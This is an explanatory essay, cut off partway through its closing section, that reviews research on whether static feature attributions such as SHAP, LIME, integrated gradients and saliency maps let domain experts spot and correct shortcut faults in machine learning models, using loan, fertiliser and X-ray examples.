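# Can static model explanations support expert feedback and correction?

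## Model explanations and the steps of a correction

A machine learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. For example, a bank that wants to forecast which applicants will repay a loan can train a model on records of past borrowers' income, debts and repayments. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit those records. The trained model then takes a new applicant's details, called features, and returns a prediction, in this case a number between 0 and 1, where a higher number favours approval. In a large neural network, every prediction depends on millions of these adjusted numbers, and nobody can find the reason for a prediction by reading them.

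A model can fit its records well by relying on features that are irrelevant to the task. If most of the bank's failed loans happened to come through one branch, the branch code will predict failure in the records, though it has no bearing on whether a person can repay. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. A loan officer would recognise the fault at once if shown that the model relied on the branch code. Loan officers, doctors and plant scientists are domain experts, meaning that they know the subject of the task but need not know any machine learning. Explanation methods might let them see what a model relies on, find its faults and help correct them.

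The most common kind of explanation is a feature attribution, which scores each part of an input by its contribution to the model's output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish attribution from explanation in general, which also includes explaining by example or by rule. They also distinguish attribution from causal effect, which is what would happen if somebody changed the feature in the world. For example, the branch code can have a large attribution but no causal effect on repayment.

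### The Shapley value

Many attribution methods build on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. An employee's share is a weighted average of the profit that employee adds by joining each possible group of colleagues. For a model, features replace employees and the output replaces profit.

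Suppose the loan model gives 0.40 when it has neither of an applicant's two features, 0.60 with income only, 0.30 with debt only, and 0.60 with both. Each feature's effect depends on which one the model gets first, so the calculation averages the effect over both orders.

| Order | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.60 = 0.00 |
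| Debt, then income | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 | 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10 |
| Average | 0.25 | −0.05 |

Income scores 0.25 and debt scores −0.05. Together they make 0.20, which is exactly the distance from the starting output of 0.40 to the final output of 0.60. For a model with d features, write v(S) for the output when the model has only the features in the set S. The Shapley value of feature i is then

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

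where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features it is one half each time, as in the table. The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so an exact calculation for 20 features needs more than a million outputs, and practical software usually estimates the values or exploits the structure of a particular type of model.

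Averaging loses information. In the loan model, debt makes no difference to this applicant once income is known, yet it scores −0.05. Suppose another model gives 0.65 with income only and 0.35 with debt only, and otherwise the same outputs. In that model, debt lowers the output by 0.05 whether or not income is known, but the scores are still 0.25 for income and −0.05 for debt. A loan officer who thinks debt should always count against an applicant would object only to the original model, but the bar chart for this applicant looks the same for both.

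Most models need a value for every feature, so removing a feature means replacing its value. The replacement usually comes from a baseline, which is a reference input or a set of them. The bank might set the missing income to zero, or average the model's outputs over the incomes of many other applicants. The choice of baseline can change the scores a great deal. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a simple model uses height, weight and gender, and the baseline is zero. A man's gender scores zero if the data code men as 0 and −10 if they code men as 1, although both versions of the model return the same output for him. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and other researchers have backed this point with proofs.

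### LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and saliency maps

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of one input, such as a text with some words missing, and collects the model's output for each copy. It then fits a weighted sum to those outputs, counting copies close to the original most. The weights in that sum serve as the scores.

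*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which uses Shapley values to score each feature's contribution to a model's output. Adding the scores to a base value, the output expected when no features are known, gives the model's output for a given case.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan et al., 2017) introduced integrated gradients, a method that follows a straight line from a baseline to the actual input. For each feature, it adds up how steeply the output responds along the line and multiplies the total by the feature's change from baseline to input. The paper states that the method does not address interactions between features or the logic a network uses, which is the same kind of loss as in the loan example.

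A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as a heat map over its pixels. Several methods can produce one, including integrated gradients.

Readers easily infer more from these scores than the scores contain. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) ran an online study with 316 people, most of whom reported little familiarity with AI. Participants answered questions about a model that rated applications for a higher credit card limit. One group of 54 saw only a chart of feature scores with a short note on its meaning. They correctly answered 67.6% of the questions whose answers were in the chart. When the chart did not contain the answer, they gave the correct response, that one cannot tell, only 28.7% of the time.

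In the interviews that preceded the study, four of nine lay interviewees used a feature's score to infer how the output would change if the feature changed. This is a mistake, because a score of −0.05 for debt, as in the loan example, does not show whether halving the debt would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. The participants changed neither a decision nor a model, but the mistake matters for correction because a person who misreads the direction of an effect will ask for the wrong change.

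### Static and interactive explanations

A static explanation appears once, and the reader can neither question nor change it. Examples are a bar chart of SHAP scores on a page and a heat map next to an X-ray. With an interactive explanation, the reader can ask a question, vary the input or edit the explanation itself, and the system responds. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) observed in *Interactivity x Explainability* that most explanations for images are still static.

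Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, call a system "interactive" if a person can either explore step by step how the model works and why it reached an output, or adapt the system so that it decides correctly, which they call correctability. Many tools offer only exploration. In *ReasonX* (2026), for example, the user can add and withdraw constraints or narrow the explanation to certain features, and receives a revised explanation each time, but the model stays the same. Probing means testing a model in this way, by asking about it or changing its input without changing the model.

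"Correction" often means either overriding a single decision or changing the model. A loan officer who sees that the model has turned down a sound applicant because of the branch code can override the decision and approve the loan. This helps one applicant, but the model will treat the next person from the same branch as it did before. Correcting the model means changing it so that it treats future cases differently. Some experiments on explanations measure only overrides. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (2024), for example, users accepted or rejected a model's label for a photograph of a bird.

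### The steps of a correction

Using an explanation to improve a model takes several steps, which different people may carry out. In the loan case, the steps might be as follows.

1. Notice a fault. The loan officer sees a high score for the branch code.
2. Identify its cause. The bank's records show that one branch handled most of the loans that failed.
3. State the correction. The officer asks for a model that ignores the branch code.
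4. Change the model. An engineer removes the feature and trains the model again.
5. Check the result. The bank tries the new model on fresh cases, to see whether the fault has gone and whether another feature, such as the postcode, has taken over its role.

A feature attribution helps an expert notice a possible problem much more than it helps them find the cause. A high score for the branch code could come from a coincidence in the records, from a clerk who entered failed loans under the wrong branch, or from a real difference between the branches' customers. The remedy is to drop the feature in the first case, repair the records in the second, and leave the model alone in the third. The chart doesn't show which case applies, so the expert has to look at the data or probe the model.

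A static explanation can still be useful within a longer exchange. Ribeiro and colleagues showed this with a program that classified newsgroup posts as being about Christianity or atheism. It classified 94.0% of held-out test posts correctly, but LIME revealed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

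The researchers then hired lay people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker looked at ten posts, with up to ten scored words in each, and marked the words that the model should stop using. The researchers deleted those words, retrained the model, and showed new explanations to new workers, for three rounds. Each chain of three workers spent about eleven minutes in total, and accuracy improved on a separate collection of web pages about the two subjects. The explanations were fixed pictures that workers could not question, so the interaction consisted of using their feedback to change the model between rounds.

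The same paper shows that the last step, checking the correction, can mislead. Ribeiro and colleagues also compared the original program with a version trained on data from which they had removed many of the misleading features by hand. The cleaned version scored lower on the posts kept aside for testing (88.6% against 94.0%) but higher on the separate web pages (69.0% against 57.3%). The test posts contained the same shortcuts as the training posts, so a team that checked its correction only against them would have concluded that it had done harm and might well have undone it.

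A large advantage of that loop was that the workers' marks corresponded exactly to parts of the model, because its features were words and an engineer can delete a word. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, pointed out that this correspondence does not hold in general. An explanation of a complex model is a simpler stand-in for it, and an edit to the explanation does not determine an edit to the model. They thought a general method for translating edits to an explanation into edits to the model was unlikely, though they expected methods for particular classes of model.

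In the loan example, suppose the officer wants debt to score −0.15 instead of −0.05. An engineer could lower the output with debt alone from 0.30 to 0.10, which would leave this applicant's final output at 0.60. The engineer could also lower the output with both features from 0.60 to 0.40, which would give debt the same score but cut the applicant's final output by a third. Both changes satisfy the officer's request, and only the officer can say which one they meant.

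Weld and Bansal's paper was also an early call for explanations that allow follow-up. They listed things that a person should be able to do after seeing an initial explanation:

- ask why the model did not choose some other answer;
- ask for more detail, perhaps about one group of cases;
- see the training examples that most influenced a prediction;
- ask which small changes would alter the output;
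- change the terms in which the system gives its explanation;
- edit the input and watch the effect;
- adjust the model.

Weld and Bansal's illustration is an imagined exchange about a program that tells dogs from fish. The program labels a picture as a fish, and LIME highlights the background. Worried by this, the user asks for the influential training images and finds that they contain sea anemones but also clownfish. The user then removes the background from the picture and tries again. Throughout the exchange, the user only probes the model. Adjusting it comes last on the list, and that is where Weld and Bansal expected the translation problem. They proposed all this as a direction for research and did not test it on users.

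### What practitioners said they wanted

In *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) report half-hour interviews with 26 practitioners who had used attribution methods like LIME and SHAP in their work, 16 of them for more than a year. Fourteen were both doctors and medical researchers and used models that diagnose disease. The other 12 were policy researchers who studied models for financial decisions such as loan approvals. Eleven of the 26 said they understood the technical details of LIME. None understood the inner workings of any other method they used.

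All 26 interviewees liked getting some understanding of deep learning models, 21 liked seeing which features counted for and against a prediction, and 18 liked comparing the importance of features. In practice, they looked at the five to eight most influential features. But 25 disliked that the explanations were not conversational, 24 disliked having no way to follow up on them, and 23 disliked being unable to ask their own questions. Twenty-four also disliked not knowing how accurate an explanation was. One interviewee worried about both relying on a wrong explanation and ignoring a right one.

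These answers are good evidence of a need among regular users. Twenty-four of the 26 raised the idea of dialogue before the interviewers asked about it, so the question is less likely to have prompted their answers. People who read attributions every week are also well placed to know where they get stuck.

The interviews support the case for probing but barely touch on correction, and they cannot show that dialogue would help anyone find or fix a fault. Nobody in the study received a faulty model to examine, and the interviewees were comparing a tool they knew with one they had to imagine. The sample did not include doctors who had tried attributions and given up, or doctors without a research career, who are closer to the usual picture of a domain expert. People can also like an explanation they have misread, and those who do not know how SHAP works have little means of telling. The interviewees'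 main requirements for a dialogue system concerned ease of use, accuracy, memory of earlier questions, speed and the choice of explanation method, and did not include a way to change the model.

The complaint about accuracy deserves as much attention as the one about conversation, because solving one does not solve the other. Lakkaraju and colleagues noted that a small change in an input can produce a very different explanation, and that running a method twice on the same input can give different results. They expected a dialogue system to have the same defects. Researchers, including some of the same authors, have since built such systems and tested them with users.

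People can also prefer an explanation without reporting that they understand the model better. Panigrahi and colleagues showed 24 people, with varying knowledge of machine learning and of birds, mock-up explanations for a program that identifies bird species. One interactive version named the part of the bird under the cursor, or marked where a named part was. Participants clearly preferred it to the static version, but their ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly. The sample was small and could have missed a modest difference. Participants also rated their own understanding, and the study did not ask them to correct a decision or a model.

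## What a feature attribution reveals about a model

An expert who suspects a fault often wants to know whether the model's output depends on a certain feature at all, since dependence on the branch code or a hospital tag would expose a shortcut. At other times the expert wants to know whether the output would rise or fall if the feature changed a little, since the wrong direction would point to a false relationship in the model. As the loan example showed, the expert cannot infer this direction from the sign of the feature's score. With SHAP, integrated gradients and similar methods, the expert also cannot infer from the size of the score whether the output depends on the feature, unless they know more about the model.

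### Different models with the same score

Suppose a plant scientist has a model that predicts how much extra grain a field will yield, in tonnes per hectare, from the amount of fertiliser on it. Fertiliser is the only feature. An amount of 0 means none, and 1 is the amount on the field in question. With a baseline of 0, SHAP and integrated gradients both give fertiliser the whole difference between the output at 1 and the output at 0. Training might have produced any of these three models:

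| Model | Attribution | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1 |
| 4z − 3z² | 1 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 0.77 | −2 |
| 4z − 4z² | 0 | 0.36 | 0.00 | −0.44 | −4 |

The models z and 4z − 3z² have the same attribution. A scientist who reads this attribution as meaning that more fertiliser would bring more grain would be right about z but not about 4z − 3z², whose output is already falling at z = 1. If the scientist knows that this field has had too much fertiliser, they may conclude that the model does not account for this and ask for a correction, even though 4z − 3z² already does.

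Of the three models, 4z − 4z² is the most sensitive to fertiliser at the present amount, and halving the fertiliser would raise its output from 0 to 1. Its score for fertiliser is nevertheless 0, so an expert looking for shortcuts would wrongly conclude that the model does not rely on fertiliser.

Integrated gradients loses information by averaging the slope between the baseline and the input. The slope of 4z − 3z² falls steadily from 4 at the baseline to −2 at the input, and its average is 1. This average does not show where the output rises and where it falls. The score is still correct, because the model predicts one tonne more with the present amount than with none.

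### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such cases exist for any moderately rich set of models, including neural networks. They treat the user's inference as a hypothesis test, a procedure for choosing between two claims. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature near this input, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the attribution and then keeps or rejects the null hypothesis, perhaps using a coin toss.

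Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the null hypothesis when it is true. Sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when the alternative is true. Each is the lowest such probability over all the models that fit the claim. A user who ignores the attribution and rejects the null hypothesis with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ. These add up to 1, so a test beats random guessing only if its specificity and sensitivity add up to more than 1.

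The theorems cover every attribution method with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over the baseline.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients if the model is smooth enough.

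The proof also assumes that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about. If the baseline is the training data, a single example outside that range can be enough. The proof further assumes that the set of possible models includes ones that combine the behaviour in question near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this.

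The proof for one feature starts with any behaviour near the input and any score. By completeness, the output at the baseline must equal the output at the input minus the score. Drawing a straight line from that value to the edge of the region near the input gives a model with the chosen behaviour and score. For example, a model can follow z exactly between 0.8 and 1.2 and still have an attribution of 0 at z = 1, if its output at the baseline, z = 0, is also 1. With several features, the same construction works on each one separately, because linearity prevents one feature's score from affecting another's.

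There is therefore a rising model and a falling model with the same score. Let r be the probability that the user rejects the null hypothesis on seeing that score. The rising model limits specificity to at most 1 − r, and the falling model limits sensitivity to at most r, so

specificity + sensitivity ≤ (1 − r) + r = 1.

No rule for reading the score can guarantee a better result than random guessing. The same argument applies to a flat model and a sloping one, so the score also cannot guarantee that a reader can tell whether the output is sensitive to a feature.

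### Tests on trained networks

This result is a worst case over a huge set of models, and training may rarely produce the ones for which the score misleads. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. They took the family of models axⁿ − x, drew a from a standard normal distribution, and asked whether the output rises or falls at an input of 1. For a range of baselines, the sign of the score was wrong more than a quarter of the time, though less than half. With n = 2, the error rate is between 29% and 31%. Someone who ignored the score and always answered "falls" would be wrong 31% of the time, so in this family the score adds almost nothing.

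They then ran experiments on eight public datasets. Five were tables, on subjects such as credit approval, the origin of wines and the age of shellfish, and three were collections of small images. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and drew 20 test cases at random. For each case they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded how the output changed. They used a program, rather than human participants, to try to infer from the attributions which direction would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

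SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Three methods that are more local sometimes did much better on tabular data: the gradient (the slope of the output at the input), LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input. On image data, all five methods were close to random guessing.

These were ordinary networks, so the problem also occurs in models that weren't built to cause it. The image results are harder to apply to experts because the tests were about single pixels, ten for each image, whereas a doctor reading a saliency map looks at regions. A map could be useless for predicting the effect of one pixel and still highlight the right part of an X-ray.

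### The cost of asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues instead propose changing the feature, running the model again and looking at the output. To find out whether the output responds to a feature, the user tries random values within a range and concludes that it does if any of them changes the output. This test never detects a response that doesn't exist, but it can miss a narrow spike in the output that lies between the values tried. The user therefore needs a limit on how steeply the output can change.

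Call that limit L, the width of the range δ, and the smallest change that matters ε. If the user varies p features together and makes n queries, the paper gives the sensitivity as

1 − [1 − (2ε / Lδ)^p]^n.

In the paper's example, the steepness limit is 1, the features vary by 5%, and a change of 1% in the output matters, so the fraction 2ε / Lδ is 0.4. By this formula, a sensitivity above 90% takes five queries with one feature, about 35 with three, and roughly 20,000 with ten, such as ten pixels where a watermark appears. The paper also proves that, in the worst case, no general strategy for choosing the queries can do much better.

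The same limit on steepness would not solve the problem for SHAP or integrated gradients, because the proof also holds for models within that limit. For a question about one feature, a few queries to the model can therefore give an expert a guarantee that the attribution cannot. The expert first has to decide which feature to ask about and over what range. A high score can help the expert choose a feature, but a score of zero is no reason to leave one out. Ruling out dependence on a combination of many features still takes many queries.

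### When attributions are informative

Attributions are exact for linear models, in which each unit of a feature always changes the output by the same amount. Dividing a feature's score by its distance from the baseline gives that amount. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) extends this to nearly linear models. It considers methods that are complete and linear, respond smoothly to changes in the model, and give a score of zero to any feature that never affects the output. The scores from these methods stay close to the slope multiplied by the distance from the baseline. The possible error grows with the model's curvature, which is how fast its slope changes.

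In the fertiliser example, the distance is 1 and the attribution equals the slope at the input minus half the curvature. For z this is 1 − 0, for 4z − 3z² it is −2 + 3, and for 4z − 4z² it is −4 + 4. The curvature term outweighs the negative slope in the second model and cancels it in the third. If the scientist knew that the curvature was always between −2 and 2, they could conclude from a score of 1 that the output was rising. The attribution is useful with this bound, but a bar chart of scores does not include it.

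The gradient is reliable for very small changes. In the table, the slope at 1 gives the right direction for all three models, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a test based on the gradient can detect local sensitivity without error if the change is small enough. How small it must be depends on the model. The model z + 0.001 sin(10,000z) stays within 0.001 of the straight line z, but its slope swings between −9 and 11, so the gradient at one point can have the wrong sign for any change that an expert would care about. For this model, the attribution from 0 to 1 shows the general trend better.

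In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) use ripples of this kind in a broader set of proofs. They start from all the models that could have produced the output and ask how far the explanation narrows them down. An explanation is informative if the remaining models, as a set, are less able to fit random labels than the original set. By this measure, the gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but informative if the slope and its rate of change both have known limits.

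Decision trees reach an output through a series of yes-or-no splits. SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth, but uninformative if the trees can be any depth. This is true even for a sum of deep trees that each use a single feature. SHAP then gives each feature's exact contribution at its current value, but the contribution at the next value could be anything.

Günther and colleagues conclude that current explanations of this kind are meaningless unless the developer vouches for the simplicity of the model or the stability of the explanation. That conclusion is too strong for some users, since the theorems depend on what the user already knows. A scientist with good reason to think a model is smooth can learn something from a score. But people usually turn to these methods because they know little about the model. One remedy in the paper is to certify how much the explanation can change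 within a stated distance of the input. For gradients, this makes the explanation informative even when the user knows only a limit on the slope.

Another remedy is to choose a baseline that matches the question. With a baseline of 0.9 instead of 0, the three fertiliser models have attributions of 0.10, −0.17 and −0.36, and all three signs are right for small changes. The impossibility result no longer applies, because the baseline now lies inside the range in question. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proves a related result for medical uses of integrated gradients. Its ideal baseline is a counterfactual, a version of the input for which the output would be different. The closer the actual baseline is to the ideal one, the lower the upper limit on the error in the scores, although a closer baseline need not give better scores in every case.

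### Features that act together

Scoring each feature separately also causes problems when features matter only in combination. Suppose a model outputs 1 if two features are both present and 0 otherwise. Adding either feature alone changes nothing, so each should score 0. Adding both changes the output by 1, so the scores should add up to 1. No two scores can meet both conditions, but a single score of 1 for the pair describes the model perfectly.

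*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proved a general version of this for self-attributing neural networks, whose output is by design a sum of contributions from parts of the input. The error is how far these contributions depart from the true effect of adding or removing every possible set of features. If each part is a single feature, some error is unavoidable for certain simple functions, and in the cases the paper computed, the minimum error grew exponentially with the number of features. If the parts are groups of features, the error can be zero, and a function with m terms needs at most m groups. The proof concerns features that act jointly on the output, as in the example of the pair, although the paper describes them as correlated.

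The groups have to match the combinations that matter, which people usually don't know in advance. Sum-of-Parts learns the groups. One component selects groups of image patches or words, with each group covering about a fifth of the input. An existing model, kept unchanged, makes a prediction from each group alone. Another component assigns each group a weight, and the output is the weighted sum of the predictions.

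On a set of everyday photographs, Sum-of-Parts raised the error rate from the original model's 9.7% to 26.7%. The nearest competitor, which kept only the fifth of each image that SHAP scored highest, had an error rate of 30.6%. The explanation also describes the new, less accurate system, not the original model. An expert who needs to find faults in the original model learns only how it responds to each group of features, not how it uses the features within a group.

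One advantage of groups is that an expert may be able to name them. In the photographs, the learned groups overlapped with the labelled objects more than those of any other method tested. You et al. also worked with cosmologists on a model that estimates two properties of the universe from maps of matter. Many groups corresponded to voids (large regions with little matter) or clusters (regions where matter is dense). On average, voids contributed 50.7% to the estimate of the overall density of matter, and clusters contributed 34.0%. The importance of voids agreed with earlier research. A cosmologist can dispute a claim about voids much more easily than a claim about a pixel, but the experts in this study interpreted the model and did not correct it.

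### Disagreement between methods

Different attribution methods often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. By conflict, they meant that the methods picked out different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. They did not count differences in the raw scores, which 24 of the 25 considered impossible to compare between methods. One participant had seen bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

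The researchers turned these complaints into measures, such as the share of top features that two explanations have in common. They compared six methods on four datasets and eight models, and found frequent disagreement across types of model and data. In an online study, they showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. The participants did not change any decision or model. They worked with these tools professionally, so a doctor or loan officer would probably find the choice no easier.

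Much of the disagreement has a clear cause. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, trace it to how methods treat interactions between features and how they treat correlated features. One of their examples is the model

3·X₁·X₂ + X₃ + 2·X₄,

where X₁ averages 0 and X₂ is equally often 1 and −1. Consider a case in which X₁ and X₂ are both 1. A method that looks at X₁ alone and averages over X₂ gives it a score of 0, because the positive and negative effects cancel. A method that starts with all the features and measures the loss when X₁ is removed gives it 3. The Shapley value splits the interaction equally and gives it 1.5. All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things.

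Correlation between features has a similar effect. In the same example, X₄ tends to be high when X₃ is high. Some methods credit X₄ only for its own term in the formula, while others also credit it for what its value implies about X₃.

GRANITE searches for regions of the data where the methods agree as closely as possible. Among cases where X₂ is 1, the interaction becomes a simple effect of X₁, and all three methods give a score of 3. This could help an expert, because they can check the claim "when X₂ is 1, X₁ raises the output" against what they know, whereas a score of 0 or 1.5 does not show the condition.

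Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually makes no sense, because the methods rest on different assumptions. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions. The impossibility theorems do not show that methods must disagree, although Sarpong and Commey cite them as proof of this. With a baseline of 0, every complete method gives the fertiliser model 4z − 3z² a score of 1, and all of them could mislead the scientist in the same way, so agreement between methods does not prove that a reader has drawn the right conclusion.

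Rankings can also change when an engineer retrains the model but keeps the same explanation method. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, studied overall rankings of features that carry much the same information, such as income and the ratio of debt to income. Depending on the random seed used in training, one good model may rely more on income and another more on the ratio. A single ranking for both models must be wrong about one of them, unless it declares a tie. The researchers found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models cut reversals to below 1%, but the averaged rankings reported ties between interchangeable features. If income drops down the ranking after a team retrains a model once to correct it, the cause may be the new seed rather than the correction, and the team would have to compare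 several retrained models to find out.

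## Whether people find faults from static explanations

The impossibility theorems limit what a reader can infer from a score, but a person may notice a fault without making a valid inference from it. A doctor who sees a heat map highlight a hospital tag has reason to suspect the model, whatever the exact scores mean. To find out how often people notice faults, researchers have given them models with known faults and recorded their opinions of the models or the decisions they made using them.

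### Faults in plain view

The best-known success is an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, who used 20 photographs to train a classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose the photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever the picture had snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

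The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers and no explanations. Eight answers were correct, but the classifier had labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students were asked whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background. The number of students who named either one rose from 12 to 25 after they saw the explanations, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

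These are large changes, but the design made the fault easy to find. Both mistakes were consistent with the model relying on snow, and 12 students had already named snow without explanations. Their courses had probably taught them that classifiers can pick up irrelevant patterns, and they didn't need expertise in zoology to know that snow is not part of a wolf. No control group saw the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the changes. The study also didn't have students correct the model or any of its decisions.

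Lay people did well in another of the paper's experiments, which compared the original newsgroup classifier with the one trained on cleaned data. Participants saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for six posts, with up to six highlighted words each, and chose the classifier they thought would work better in the real world. In all four conditions, each with 100 people, participants were good at picking the cleaned version, although the original was more accurate on the held-out posts. They did better when an algorithm chose posts that covered the most important words than when it chose posts at random. Seeing the two together makes the original classifier's odd words stand out, but an expert with only one model to inspect has nothing to compare it with.

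Doctors and researchers have found shortcuts in medical models too. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large set of hospital records. Closer inspection showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. The model could misjudge patients' chances if the pattern of religious visits changed. A doctor can spot this fault because the feature has a name and an obvious meaning. But such cases become known because somebody found the fault, so they don't show how often people look at an explanation and miss one.

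### Shortcuts that the reader does not expect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when the reader does not know which shortcut to look for. They used X-rays of hands, which show a child's stage of development, X-rays of knees with arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each collection, they added a shortcut (a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. For example, the tag "MGH" appeared on the hand X-rays of children before puberty.

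To confirm that a model relied on the tag, the researchers took images without it that the model had assigned to some other class. They added the tag and counted how often the answer changed to "pre-puberty". This gives the spurious score:

spurious score = P(answer is "pre-puberty" with the tag | answer was something else without it)

A model counted as spurious if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three shortcuts. The score comes from probing the model, and someone has to think of a shortcut before they can calculate its score.

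The researchers then made saliency maps with four methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. They compared pairs of maps with an index of visual similarity on which identical images score 1. They counted scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and over 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of scores across the four methods for the hand X-rays.

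| Measure | Maps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Spurious model's map of an image with the shortcut, and an ideal map that marks only the shortcut | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Cause for concern | Spurious and normal models' maps of an image without the shortcut | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | Spurious and normal models' maps of an image with the shortcut | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

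The known-signal values suggest that a reader who suspects the tag, and looks at an image that has one, will see it highlighted. For the blurred background, the maps look little like the ideal map, so they give little help even to a reader who suspects the blur.

Maps from normal models also tended to highlight the tag, although these models did not rely on it. The false-alarm values, which measure the similarity between the normal models' maps and the ideal map for a spurious model, were between 0.46 and 0.61 for hands and between 0.73 and 0.81 for dogs. An expert who objects to a highlighted tag may therefore be asking to correct a fault that the model does not have.

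A high value on the cause-for-concern measure is bad, because it means that the spurious model's map looks like a sound model's. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown shortcut, but the scores alone do not establish this. With the tag, three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the researchers' own scale, so the two models' maps did differ. But that difference helps only a reader who has both maps and knows which model is sound.

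The way attributions work provides a better argument for the conclusion. An attribution divides the output for one image among the parts of that image, so if the image has no tag, no tag pixels can receive a score. With integrated gradients, for example, a pixel that matches the baseline always scores zero. The researchers used an all-black image as the baseline, so if the corner where the tag would go is black, it scores zero even if the model would respond strongly to a tag there. The reader sees a map of the rest of the hand and has no reason to suspect that the model responds to tags.

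To find the shortcut, the reader has to open an image that contains it, ask for an explanation of the class it predicts, and recognise the highlighted part as irrelevant. If one X-ray in 20 had a tag, someone who checked ten at random would have a 60% chance of seeing no tags.

Two other kinds of explanation have the same weakness. Concept activation measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as "hospital tag", that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. It was also less prone to false alarms than the saliency maps. But if the user tests only medical concepts, such as the bones of the wrist, a spurious model's scores look much like a normal model's. Training point ranking lists the training images that most influenced an output. For a tagged X-ray, these are mostly other tagged X-rays,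 but the user must first choose a tagged X-ray and then notice what the listed images have in common.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people. About half had trained a machine learning model before, and 51 were machine learning researchers or practitioners. Participants judged a program that identifies dog breeds, with one of three kinds of explanation or with its predictions alone. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and gave a reason. The median ratings were as follows.

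| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

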